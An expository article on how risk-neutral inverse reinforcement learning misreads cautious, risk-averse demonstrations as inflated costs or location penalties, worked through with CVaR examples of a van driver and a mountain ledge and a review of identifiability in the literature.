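# How risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning misreads cautious demonstrations as altered costs

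## Risk-neutral reward learning and cautious demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. Researchers use it when a goal is easier to show than to write down. They record a demonstrator, such as a person driving or flying a model helicopter, and an algorithm, the learner, searches for preferences under which the recorded behavior makes sense. A machine can then plan with those preferences, even in places where nobody recorded anything. Most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator cares only about average results. People who avoid hazards often care about more than the average, and the learner then attributes to them preferences they do not have.

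### Costs, policies and planning

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A cost function c(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the agent tries to keep the total low. Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

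A van driver has to deliver a parcel across a mountain range. The valley road takes 35 minutes in any weather. The pass takes 20 minutes when it is clear (probability 0.80), 40 minutes behind a snowplough (0.15), and 120 minutes when the driver finds it closed and has to turn back (0.05). The states are the fork between the two roads, the three conditions of the pass, the valley road and the destination. The cost is time in minutes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The driver's only choice is at the fork. The pass has an expected cost of 0.80 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 120 = 28 minutes, so a planner that minimizes expected cost chooses the pass.

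Planning derives a policy from costs and dynamics, while IRL infers costs from behavior and dynamics. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The learner seldom searches over all possible reward functions. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only the weights to find, and many later methods do the same. Even then, more than one set of weights can explain the behavior. Zero cost everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so each algorithm needs a further principle to choose among them. This ambiguity exists even when the demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner assumes, and a cautious demonstrator adds a separate problem.

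Copying the demonstrator's actions, known as behavior cloning, works as long as the environment stays the same. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for IRL in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a cloned policy depends on the dynamics it came from, while a reward can in principle transfer to dynamics the learner has never seen. If the road authority roofs over the pass so that it never closes, a learner that copied the driver's habit will keep taking the valley road, whereas a planner with the driver's real costs would compare the two roads again.

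Arora and Doshi (2018) go further in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claiming that even a small change in the environment's noise can ruin a copied policy but does not affect whether the reward transfers. This is true of the demonstrator's own costs, but it may not be true of a cost function into which the learner has mixed something else. Rawat and Rust (2026) similarly warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a self-driving car whose learned rewards mix preferences with city traffic dynamics may drive well in the city and fail in the countryside. The problem matters in practice, since the largest application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to recommend routes.

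### The risk-neutral assumption

Write C for the total cost of a trip, the sum of c(s, a) over its steps, and E[C | π] for its expected value under policy π. The simplest IRL model assumes that the demonstrator's policy π_D satisfies

E[C | π_D] ≤ E[C | π] for every policy π.

A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected cost alone, so it is indifferent between a certain 28 minutes and the gamble on the pass.

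Real demonstrations are never perfectly optimal, so most current methods model the demonstrator's choices as noisy. In the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(−β Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking a now and continuing under the same model, and β sets how strongly cost affects the choice. The pass has an expected cost 7 minutes lower than the valley, so with β = 0.2 per minute the model driver is e^1.4, or about 4, times as likely to choose it and takes the valley about one day in five.

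This noise does not model caution. At any positive β, the model predicts that the driver is more likely to take the road with the lower expected cost, so with these costs it cannot account for a driver who takes the valley nine days out of ten. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) distinguishes randomness in the agent's own choices, which follows the exponential rule, from randomness in the environment, where the model still weights each outcome by its plain probability.

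A closely related method applies the exponential rule to whole paths. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy while matching the demonstrator's average features. When each action has only one possible result, a path's probability under this distribution falls exponentially with its cost. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, modeling the road network as deterministic.

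For random transitions they used an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behavior. Rawat and Rust note that it creates a bias toward risk-seeking. In the van example, the approximation averages exp(−β × cost) over the outcomes of the pass, and the low-cost outcome dominates that average. At β = 0.2 the pass comes out about 16 times as likely as the valley, compared with 4 times in the Boltzmann model. However high a learner using this approximation set the cost of a closure, the pass would still be more likely than the valley. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. This removes the bias and restores a Boltzmann rule with expected costs. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

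The assumption that people maximize expected reward is older than the name IRL. Rawat and Rust trace one line of work to Kalman's 1964 paper on linear control systems with quadratic costs. Another comes from economists who, from the 1980s on, inferred preferences from sequences of choices under the same assumption. Methods for risk-averse planning existed for most of that time. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) credits Howard and Matheson with bringing risk into Markov decision processes in 1972.

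Researchers were probably slow to include risk in the inverse problem in large part because risk-neutral agents are easier to model. An agent that minimizes expected cost needs only the current state to choose its actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a risk-sensitive agent may also have to keep track of what it has gained so far. In their example, a person chooses between a certain 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. Someone who already has 1,000 euros may well take the gamble when someone with nothing would not.

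They also prove that risk attitude makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic. The 2008 taxi model used a deterministic road map, so its good fit is not evidence that taxi drivers are risk-neutral.

### Risk aversion and conditional value-at-risk

A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Its risk attitude is the rule that turns its distribution of costs into a single number. One common rule is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) explains that CVaR equals the expected cost at α = 1 and tends to the worst possible cost as α approaches zero.

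At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the pass is its average travel time over the worst half of outcomes. That half consists of all the closures (probability 0.05), all the slow trips (0.15) and enough of the clear trips to make up the remaining 0.30. The average is (0.05 × 120 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.30 × 20) / 0.5 = 36 minutes. The valley road always takes 35 minutes, so its CVaR is 35 at every α, and a driver with α = 0.5 chooses it. Above an α of about 0.53, the driver chooses the pass instead.

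The textbook formula for CVaR can give the wrong value when outcomes are discrete. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) defines CVaR for continuous distributions as the expected cost given that the cost reaches a certain quantile. With three discrete outcomes and α = 0.5, that quantile is 20 minutes. Every trip takes at least that long, so the formula gives 28 minutes, as if the driver had no aversion to risk. The general definition in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) averages over quantiles, which splits the clear trips as above and gives 36 minutes.

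The CVaR of 36 minutes is also an ordinary expected cost under different probabilities, and most of the later argument depends on this reading. Each outcome has a true probability p and a weight q that the agent in effect gives it. CVaR at level α is the highest expected cost that any choice of weights can produce, provided that the weights sum to one and no outcome's weight exceeds p/α. At α = 0.5, no weight can be more than double the true probability. The maximum comes from raising the weights of the worst outcomes first, as far as the limit allows, and lowering those of the best.

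| Outcome on the pass | Minutes | p | q at α = 0.5 | q at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Behind a snowplough | 40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Closed | 120 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected minutes | | 28 | 36 | 80 |

The driver with α = 0.5 therefore makes the same choice as a risk-neutral driver who thinks the pass closes one day in ten. The cautious driver may still know that it closes one day in twenty, because the distorted probabilities describe how the driver chooses rather than what the driver believes.

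Risk measures can also describe someone who does not know the odds. In the Ellsberg paradox, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one whose mix they do not know, whichever color wins the prize. No single estimate of the unknown mix fits both bets. Singh and colleagues use coherent risk measures to cover both dislike of risk and dislike of unknown odds. Each measure is the highest expected cost over some set of distributions. If the set contains only the nominal distribution p, the agent is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, the agent considers only the worst case, and CVaR lies between the two.

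When CVaR applies to the total cost of a trip with many steps, the distorted transition probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains. In general, therefore, one fixed set of altered dynamics will not reproduce a cautious agent's plan.

### Caution that the learner records as cost

Suppose a risk-neutral learner that knows the true probabilities observes the driver with α = 0.5 taking the valley road every day. Under the driver's actual costs, the pass has the lower expected cost, so those costs are inconsistent with the driver's choice under the learner's model. The model has no parameter for risk attitude and its probabilities are fixed, so the learner can only adjust the costs. If it adjusts only the cost of a closure, it must raise that cost from 120 minutes to at least 260 before the valley road becomes optimal.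 This is cost inflation, a rise in inferred cost that lets a risk-neutral model reproduce risk-averse behavior. The fitted model then predicts the driver's choice at this fork perfectly but overstates how much the driver minds a closed road. The error comes from misspecification, a mismatch between how the demonstrator chooses and how the learner assumes the demonstrator chooses. Lazzati and Metelli describe the general result as a reward function that captures the risk attitude only indirectly, mixed in with the task.

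Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, sought to drop the assumption that demonstrators are risk-neutral. Neuroeconomists had already fitted people's attitudes to risk, but with narrower models. Majumdar and colleagues described their work as, to their knowledge, the first attempt at IRL under general risk measures, and tested it on ten people in a driving game. Others have followed, including *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which addresses demonstrators with risk-averse objectives. Risk neutrality nevertheless remains the usual assumption. Lazzati and Metelli wrote in 2025 that most IRL models assume a risk-neutral agent, and the demonstrator in Villin and colleagues' 2026 work on transfer maximizes an expected reward plus an entropy term.

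Anyone given a cost function learned this way therefore has several questions to answer before planning with it. Which costs did the learner raise, and by how much? Was it possible to tell from the demonstrations whether the cost was high or the demonstrator was cautious about an ordinary one? What predictions follow from the learned costs if the probability of the hazard, the noise or the dynamics change? How large has the error been in experiments with people and with simulated demonstrators? If a particular cost function is suspect, which test or new demonstration would reveal the error, and which correction would fix it?

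## Working out which costs the learner will raise

The van driver's road over the pass has three possible outcomes, but two are enough to show the arithmetic of cost inflation. In a simpler case, a demonstrator walking to a mountain hut can take either a ledge or a safe path. The ledge costs 5 to walk, plus another 100 if the demonstrator falls, which happens with probability p = 0.02. The safe path always costs 8. The expected cost of the ledge is 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, so a risk-neutral walker would take the ledge.

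The demonstrator ranks the routes by CVaR at α = 0.1, the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes. On the ledge, a fifth of those outcomes are falls and the rest are uneventful crossings. The ledge's CVaR is therefore 5 + 100 × 0.02/0.1 = 25, so the demonstrator always takes the safe path. A much less cautious demonstrator would do the same, since 5 + 2/α exceeds the safe path's cost of 8 for every α below 2/3.

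### Costs that would explain the detour

Suppose a risk-neutral learner receives these trips as its data. It has the correct dynamics, including the 0.02, and the correct walking costs of 5 and 8. It has to infer the cost of a fall, F', and the total location penalty on the ledge, D. The fall cost is an outcome cost: the walker pays it only if the accident happens. The walker pays the location penalty for being on the ledge, fall or no fall. Under the learner's model, the safe path is optimal only if

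5 + 0.02F' + D ≥ 8, which is the same as 0.02F' + D ≥ 3.

The true costs (F' = 100, D = 0) give 2 on the left, so they don't satisfy the inequality. If the learner adjusts only the fall cost, F' must be at least 150. If it keeps F' at 100, D must be at least 1. If it has no fall cost, D must be at least 3, of which 2 units stand in for the expected cost of falling and only 1 comes from caution. A location penalty therefore doesn't by itself show that the demonstrator was cautious, because a learner with no fall cost would also infer one from a risk-neutral walker who avoided a ledge with a 4% chance of a fall.

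*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterized the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Here, if neither cost can be negative, that set is every pair (F', D) on or above the line from (150, 0) to (0, 3).

| Costs | Fall cost F' | Location penalty D | Expected cost of the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 100 | 0 | 7 |
| Solution A | 160 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Solution B | 1000 | 0 | 25 |
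| Solution C | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Solutions A, B and C all make the safe path optimal. Solution A raises the fall cost by little more than the minimum. Solution B matches the demonstrator's valuation of the ledge, 25. Under solution C, a fall costs nothing, but the walker dislikes being on the ledge. At this fork, one unit of location penalty has the same effect as 50 units of fall cost. This ratio is 1/p, where p is the probability of a fall, so the solutions can favor different paths when p changes.

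Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that infer forbidden states or actions from demonstrations. A path through a certain state earns 10, a path around it earns 9, and the demonstrator always goes around. A penalty of slightly more than 1 on that state would explain the choice, and so would a rule forbidding it. Their example includes no accidents, so the explanation has to involve the state itself. If the path through that state also carried a small chance of a fall, a higher cost on the fall could also explain the choice.

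All these figures depend on keeping the walking costs fixed. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so only the ratios between costs matter, and some learners set the scale differently. Singh and colleagues make the feature weights sum to one. Under that convention, with one weight per unit of walking and one per fall, the true costs become about 0.0099 and 0.9901, and Solution A becomes about 0.0062 and 0.9938. The weight on falls is almost unchanged, while the weight on walking is more than a third lower. A check for inflation in a learned cost function should therefore compare the fall cost with the cost of the detour. That ratio is 33 under the true costs and at least 50 under any solution without a location penalty.

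### How far the fall cost rises

Solution B follows from a general rule. Number the outcomes i, with costs c_i, true probabilities p_i and distorted probabilities q_i. Then

Σ q_i c_i = Σ p_i × (q_i / p_i) × c_i.

The left side is the cautious demonstrator's valuation. The right side is an ordinary expected cost, except that each outcome's cost is multiplied by that outcome's q/p. A risk-neutral learner that scales the costs this way therefore reproduces the valuation exactly. On the ledge, a fall has q = 0.2 and p = 0.02, so the factor is 10 and F' = 1000. When Singh and colleagues try to infer costs and risk attitude together, the same product appears in their optimality conditions, where the probability weights multiply the cost weights.

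The 5 for walking needs no factor, because the walker incurs it in every outcome and the distorted probabilities sum to one. Applying the rule to whole trips instead gives different numbers with the same total. A trip with a fall goes from 105 to 1050, and an uneventful crossing goes from 5 to about 4.1, because its weight drops from 0.98 to 0.8. In general, full reproduction makes bad outcomes look worse and good ones better than they are. For the van driver at α = 0.1, a closed pass would go from 120 minutes to 1200, a trip behind the snowplough from 40 to about 133, and a clear trip from 20 to zero.

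CVaR never gives an outcome of probability p a weight above p/α, so it multiplies the probability by at most 1/α. Godbout and Durand (2025) call this limit a "perturbation budget" in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They also point out that the changes are multiplicative, so an outcome with zero probability keeps zero weight however cautious the agent is.

If the fall is the worst outcome, it receives the maximum possible weight, which is q = p/α when p is at most α and q = 1 when p is larger. The factor q/p therefore stays at 1/α up to p = α and equals 1/p beyond it. The table shows this for α = 0.1 on ledges that differ only in how likely a fall is.

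| p on the demonstrated ledge | q | q/p | F' that matches the demonstrator's valuation | Least F' that matches the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 | 1000 | 600 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 1000 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 1000 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 6 |

The last column is 3/p, the smallest fall cost that makes the safe path optimal without a location penalty. Once p reaches 0.03, this is no more than the true cost of 100, so the true cost already explains the choice and the learner does not have to raise it. A demonstrator with α = 0.1 starts taking the ledge when p falls below 0.003. The learner therefore has to inflate the cost only between those two probabilities, and the smallest sufficient factor grows from 1 at p = 0.03 to 10 at p = 0.003. This factor cannot exceed q/p, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken the ledge. Demonstrations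 therefore distort a risk-neutral fit most when the demonstrator only just declined a rare hazard.

On a route with several hazards, p is the probability of an accident over the whole trip. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* models CVaR over many steps as an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities at each step. The product of the multipliers along any path can be at most 1/α, so the adversary cannot apply the full 1/α at every step. Suppose the route crosses ten such ledges and the first fall ends the trip. The chance of a fall is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18. This is more than α, so the inflation factor is about 5.5 instead of 10. Calculating it separately for each ledge would overestimate the inflation by nearly a factor of two.

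### What decides between a fall cost and a location penalty

The inequality determines how much the learner must add to the expected cost of the ledge, but the available features can determine which cost it raises, even before it sees any data. Suppose the cost function is a weighted sum of features and every feature describes the stretch of ground the walker has chosen. A crossing with a fall then has the same features as a crossing without one, so F' must be zero. The inequality reduces to 5 + D ≥ 8, and the learner must arrive at solution C or another location penalty of at least 3. Knowing the exact fall probability p does not help, because p only multiplies F'. More demonstrations can change the size of D but cannot make it a cost of falling.

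The names of a learner's features may not show whether they are all location features. In a grid world where a fall puts the walker in a separate ravine cell, a penalty on that cell is in effect an outcome cost. The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues is a clearer case of a learner with only location features. It described a route by 22 counts, which covered miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by kind. If some drivers avoided a road because of its crashes, the model could record their avoidance only as a higher cost for roads of that kind.

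Even if the learner has a feature for falling, the demonstrations contain no falls, because the demonstrator never stepped onto the ledge. Gleave and Toyer note that the reward functions consistent with a set of demonstrations may disagree only in states that never appear in those demonstrations, and the state after a fall is one of them.

The training procedure then tends to favor the location penalty. In Ziebart and colleagues' method, each step changes a weight in proportion to the difference between how often its feature occurs under the current model and in the demonstrations. If the model takes the ledge with probability π, it produces an average of π ledge crossings and 0.02π falls per trip, while the demonstrations contain neither. D therefore grows 50 times as fast as F', and each unit of D adds 50 times as much to the expected cost of the ledge. If both start at zero, D ≈ 4 and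 F' ≈ 0.08 by the time the ledge costs 9, which is very close to solution C. If the learner starts from the true costs, the safe path becomes optimal at D ≈ 1, with F' at 100.02.

This result depends on the units. If the modeler records each fall as 50 instead of 1, both features contribute equally, and the same learner goes from the true costs to F' = 125 and D = 0.5. The scale of the features therefore determines how much of the demonstrator's caution the learner attributes to a higher cost of falling and how much to a cost of being on ledges.

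A few ledge crossings in the data can have the opposite effect on the fit. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the ledge once in twenty trips and does not fall. A model that matches this crossing frequency expects 0.001 falls per trip, but the data contain none, so training keeps raising F' and lowering D to compensate, and neither ever settles. The learner therefore infers an enormous aversion to falls from one safe crossing. Ziebart and colleagues mention in a footnote that a learner can make better use of limited data by removing the variance caused by the environment's randomness. Doing so would remove this drift.

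In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer constraints from the paths a demonstrator did not take. Their method learns the dynamics from safe demonstrations, generates nearby paths that would have earned more, and uses those paths as synthetic examples of violations. On the mountain, it would generate the ledge route, which saves 3 in walking cost, and mark the ledge as off limits. Each action in their formulation has a single result, so it cannot represent a 2% chance of falling. The method can attribute the detour only to a prohibition, which works like a location penalty without an upper limit. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than earlier offline methods, but the demonstrators in those tasks really were obeying hard constraints.

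Regularization, a penalty that steers the learner toward simple cost functions, also tends to favor the location penalty. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell penalized the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. In the ledge example, the learner minimizes F' + D subject to 0.02F' + D ≥ 3. The solution is F' = 0 and D = 3, because satisfying the inequality through the fall cost alone would take 150 units. Methods that infer constraints need a similar penalty. Liu and colleagues note that forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit is a trivial solution, so these methods penalize the size of the forbidden set and keep the prohibitions that explain a detour.

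A prior centered on plausible costs gives different results from a penalty that pulls every cost toward zero. Suppose the modeler uses normal priors, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100 for the fall cost, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the location penalty. The most probable costs that satisfy the inequality are then F' = 140 and D = 0.2. Most of the inflation is now in the fall cost, because an extra 40 on a fall is less improbable under this prior than an extra 1 on the ledge. A Bayesian learner that reports the whole posterior distribution would at least show the range of possible costs, though its prior would still determine their relative probabilities along the line.

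### Margins, entropy and the size of the costs

Some learners look for the costs that maximize the margin by which the demonstrator's choice beats the alternatives. Ng and Russell's version, as summarized in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), limits the rewards so that they cannot grow forever, and can subtract a sparsity penalty λ for each unit of reward. On the ledge, the margin is 0.02F' + D − 3. If each cost can be at most 1000 and λ is below 0.02, both costs rise to 1000. If λ is between 0.02 and 1, D rises to 1000 and F' stays at zero. If λ is above 1, D drops to its minimum of 3. A learner with only a fall feature and a small λ would arrive at solution B, but only because the modeler happened to set the limit at 1000.

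Learners based on maximum causal entropy instead fit how often the demonstrator makes each choice. With the noise parameter β at 1, the model takes the ledge 45% of the time under solution A, 27% under solution C, and almost never under solution B. A long run of safe trips therefore raises the fitted costs well above the minimum. If the demonstrator takes the ledge once in twenty trips, the best fit has 0.02F' + D ≈ 5.9. That could be a fall cost of 297, a location penalty of 5.9, or any mixture of the two, since the model's choices depend only on the sum. If the demonstrator never takes the ledge, no finite costs fit best, and the reported numbers depend on the regularization or on when training stops. Some of this rise in costs comes from the noise model and would occur even if the demonstrator were risk-neutral.

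The approximation for random transitions in Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method leaves the learner fewer places to add cost. Under it, no closure cost could make the pass less likely than the valley. Similarly, on the mountain at β = 1, the ledge stays nearly 20 times as likely as the safe path however high F' goes, and only a location penalty of about 3 can reverse this. A learner that uses the approximation will therefore fit the detour with a location penalty even if it has a fall feature.

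Richer demonstrations can produce solution B for a better reason than an arbitrary limit. Suppose the learner also sees days when the safe path is longer, and the demonstrator still takes it when it costs 24 but switches to the ledge when it costs 26. A learner that can adjust only the fall cost then needs 5 + 0.02F' to lie between 24 and 26, so F' must lie between 950 and 1050. The extra data narrow the inflated estimate of the fall cost but don't bring it closer to the true value of 100.

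### Avoided regions as a map of risk

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics system that infers risk from the regions people avoid and the detours they make. A robot using it is meant to carry a cup of water in a wide arc around a laptop, for example. The system outputs a risk field, which gives each point in the robot's view a value that depends on the object there and the object the robot is carrying.

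A person moved objects around a tabletop in seven videos of 30 seconds to two minutes each. For each movement, the software identified the objects that the person had to steer around because they lay on the straight line between the start and the end. It recorded how far the carried object stayed from them, and a small neural network learned to predict the distribution of those distances for new pairs of objects. The method combined these predictions with a prior from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

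The combination follows Bayes' rule. The probability of being safe within distance d of an object is the share of safe distances that are below d, times the prior probability that the pair is safe, divided by how common distances below d are overall. Chen and colleagues point out that safe demonstrations alone are not enough to compute the last quantity. They assume it is the same for all pairs of objects, so they can drop it without changing how the pairs rank at a given distance. They also assume that risk never increases with distance. The result is a relative score, and they say its absolute value has no physical meaning.

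The system does not separate the probability of an accident from its severity. The prior has the form of a probability, but the language model's rating covers both, so a likely but harmless spill could get the same score as an unlikely and ruinous one. The distances also reflect the person's risk attitude. A person may keep a cup far from a laptop because spills are common, because laptops are expensive, or because that person is cautious. The instructions added to this by asking the person to move the objects in a natural, non-risky way. In terms of the ledge example, the field is closest to solution C, since the penalty attaches to being near the object. For planning, the field becomes a minimum clearance around each object.

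This need not matter for a robot meant to keep the distances a careful person would keep, and the system did well on that task. Seventeen people ranked five videos of routes with a cup in each of two scenes, and the model agreed with them on the most and least risky route in both. In 16 robot trials, 14 raters gave the system's routes the top rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for routes that a person steered by remote control and 14 or fewer for each of two learned robot policies. The system received one of the top two ratings 196 times, and the human operator 191 times. The raters judged how risky the routes looked, not how much time the detours added, so their scores would not show whether the robot kept a wider clearance than the hazard warranted.

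## Deciding whether the data can tell high costs from caution

The ledge calculations started from a demonstrator known to be cautious, but a learner sees only the trips. At that fork, the demonstrator takes the safe path whenever

5 + w × F > 8,

where F is the cost of a fall and w is the weight the demonstrator gives to falling. Any combination with w × F above 3 explains the trips. A risk-neutral learner fixes w at the true probability, 0.02, and puts everything else into F. The demonstrator could have several reasons for a larger w.

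### Rival explanations of a detour

| Explanation | w | F |
|---|---|---|
| High cost: the demonstrator is risk-neutral and dreads falling | 0.02 | 1000 |
| Risk aversion: the demonstrator uses CVaR at α = 0.1 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Pessimism: the demonstrator believes that one crossing in five ends in a fall | 0.20 | 100 |
| Unknown odds: the demonstrator thinks the chance is between 0.01 and 0.20 and plans for the worst | 0.20 | 100 |
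| Private knowledge: the demonstrator can see ice, which raises the chance to 0.20 that day | 0.20 | 100 |

The ledge is valued at 25 in every row. Varying the length of the safe path narrowed the inflated fall cost to between 950 and 1050, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations because all five demonstrators switch to the ledge at the same length. Combinations of the explanations also fit, such as a fall cost of 200 with a weight of 0.10.

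The right fix depends on which explanation is true. A robot should not copy a pessimist's detours, because the pessimist would start crossing after learning the real odds. A demonstrator with α = 0.1 would still take the safe path even knowing those odds.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which a person judges moves in a grid, wrongly believing that a step off the left edge leads back in on the right. The step actually goes nowhere and earns a negative reward. A learner that knows the true transitions, and assumes that the person does too, assigns a high reward to walking into the edge.

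The demonstrator's private knowledge is harder to notice. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who fit such models usually assume the person sees more of the state than the observer does, so a fixed rule can look random to the observer. Suppose ice covers the ledge one day in ten, a fifth of icy crossings end in a fall, and dry crossings never do. The average chance of a fall is 0.02, which matches the learner's model. A risk-neutral demonstrator with the true costs crosses on dry days and goes around on icy ones. If the recordings come only from icy days, they show someone who never crosses. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits states, its learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints.

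*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tried to infer preferences, false beliefs and a bias toward immediate rewards together, from short sequences of actions in simple grid worlds. A few actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences. The Bayesian model could still return a range of explanations like those people gave, which is more useful than a single wrong answer given with high confidence.

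Even when a demonstrator is risk-neutral and has correct beliefs, its behavior doesn't fully determine the costs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior under fixed dynamics identifies a reward only up to a potential. A potential assigns each state a number that the learner can add to the cost of entering the state and subtract from the cost of leaving it. If the learner assigns 100 to the state after a fall, the fall itself costs nothing and stepping onto the ledge costs 0.02 × 100 = 2 more. Behavior at the fork stays the same at any level of noise, which is why the learner could replace 50 units of fall cost with one unit of location penalty.

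*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that not knowing how the demonstrator plans creates a worse problem. Watching a risk-neutral demonstrator act optimally under every possible dynamics would determine their rewards, up to constants and scale. If the planning rule is also unknown, more tasks may not help. Someone who longs to fall and always picks the option they like least would take the safe path on every mountain, just as someone who fears falling and chooses well would. The data can therefore separate cost from caution only after the modeler limits how the demonstrator might choose.

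One response is to report every cost function that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) computes the set of rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most an amount the modeler sets. This method could treat a cautious demonstrator as an imperfect one. Under the true costs, the safe path is 1 unit worse in expectation than the ledge, so the set contains the true costs only if the modeler allows a shortfall of at least 1. If the safe path lengthened to 24, the same demonstrator would still take it, and the allowance would have to be at least 17. A larger allowance also lets in more wrong cost functions. The set includes useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, however small the allowance is.

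### Probability weights and costs as products

Singh and colleagues give the ambiguity a general form. Suppose an option has outcomes j, and its cost is a weighted sum of features h. Write c(h) for the weight on feature h, φ_h(j) for the amount of that feature in outcome j, and v(j) for the weight that the demonstrator gives to outcome j. The demonstrator then values the option at

Σ_j Σ_h v(j) c(h) φ_h(j).

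The two sets of weights enter the conditions for an optimal choice only through the products z_jh = v(j)c(h). Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which turns these conditions into a linear program. Its solutions bound the products and can be used to predict choices without separating cost from caution.

Separating them requires a further step. Scale the cost weights to sum to one, as Singh and colleagues do, and the products for the cautious demonstrator on the ledge are:

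| Outcome | Walking | Falls | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.0020 | 0.1980 | 0.2000 |
| No fall | 0.0079 | 0.7921 | 0.8000 |
| Column sum | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 1 |

The cost weights sum to one, so each row sums to v(j), and the probability weights sum to one, so each column sums to c(h). These sums reproduce the table only if it has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. Here the lower row is four times the upper one, and the sums give a weight of 0.2 on falling and a fall cost 100 times the cost of a unit of walking.

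The recovery therefore depends on the data determining z, and trips past the ledge do not determine it. Walking costs 5 whether or not the demonstrator falls, so only the column sum for walking affects the choice. The entry for falls in the "no fall" row has no effect because no falls occur in that case. The choice then depends only on the ratio 0.1980/0.0099 = 20, and the high-cost explanation has a different rank-one table with the same ratio.

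Singh and colleagues leave out a rank constraint because it would make the problem non-convex, so the linear program can also return blends of explanations. The average of the tables for the high-cost and risk-averse explanations fits the trips as well as either table does. Its sums give a weight of 0.11 and a fall cost of about 182, which isn't correct under either explanation.

Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether different solutions give tightly clustered cost weights and whether each table is close to rank one. Both checks can mislead here. A rank-one table has a second singular value of zero, and the blend's is only about a two-thousandth of its first, so the blend looks close to rank one. The normalized weights on falls are 0.990 and 0.999 under the two explanations, which looks like a tight cluster, but the ratio of the weights within each explanation shows that the fall costs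 differ tenfold.

Data can determine more of z when one outcome affects several features. Suppose people fall from the ledge only when rocks come down, and on a third route the same rockfall hurts nobody but adds 10 units of walking. If that route otherwise costs 5, its expected cost is 5.2, but the cautious demonstrator treats its cost as 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7. A demonstrator who prefers a certain walk of 6 must give the rockfall a weight above 0.1. No fall cost can explain that choice, because nobody falls on either route. This rules out the high-cost explanation but not pessimism or unknown odds, since both raise v as caution does.

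With v fixed at the true probabilities, a risk-neutral learner can adjust only the cost weights. It can still match the demonstrator on falls by multiplying their cost by q/p, here 10, because falls occur in only one outcome. Walking occurs in both outcomes, and matching the demonstrator would take a factor of 10 when rocks fall and about 0.82 when they do not. The learner has only one weight for walking, so it would have to explain the refusal of the third route by adding a location penalty there or treating the choice as noise.

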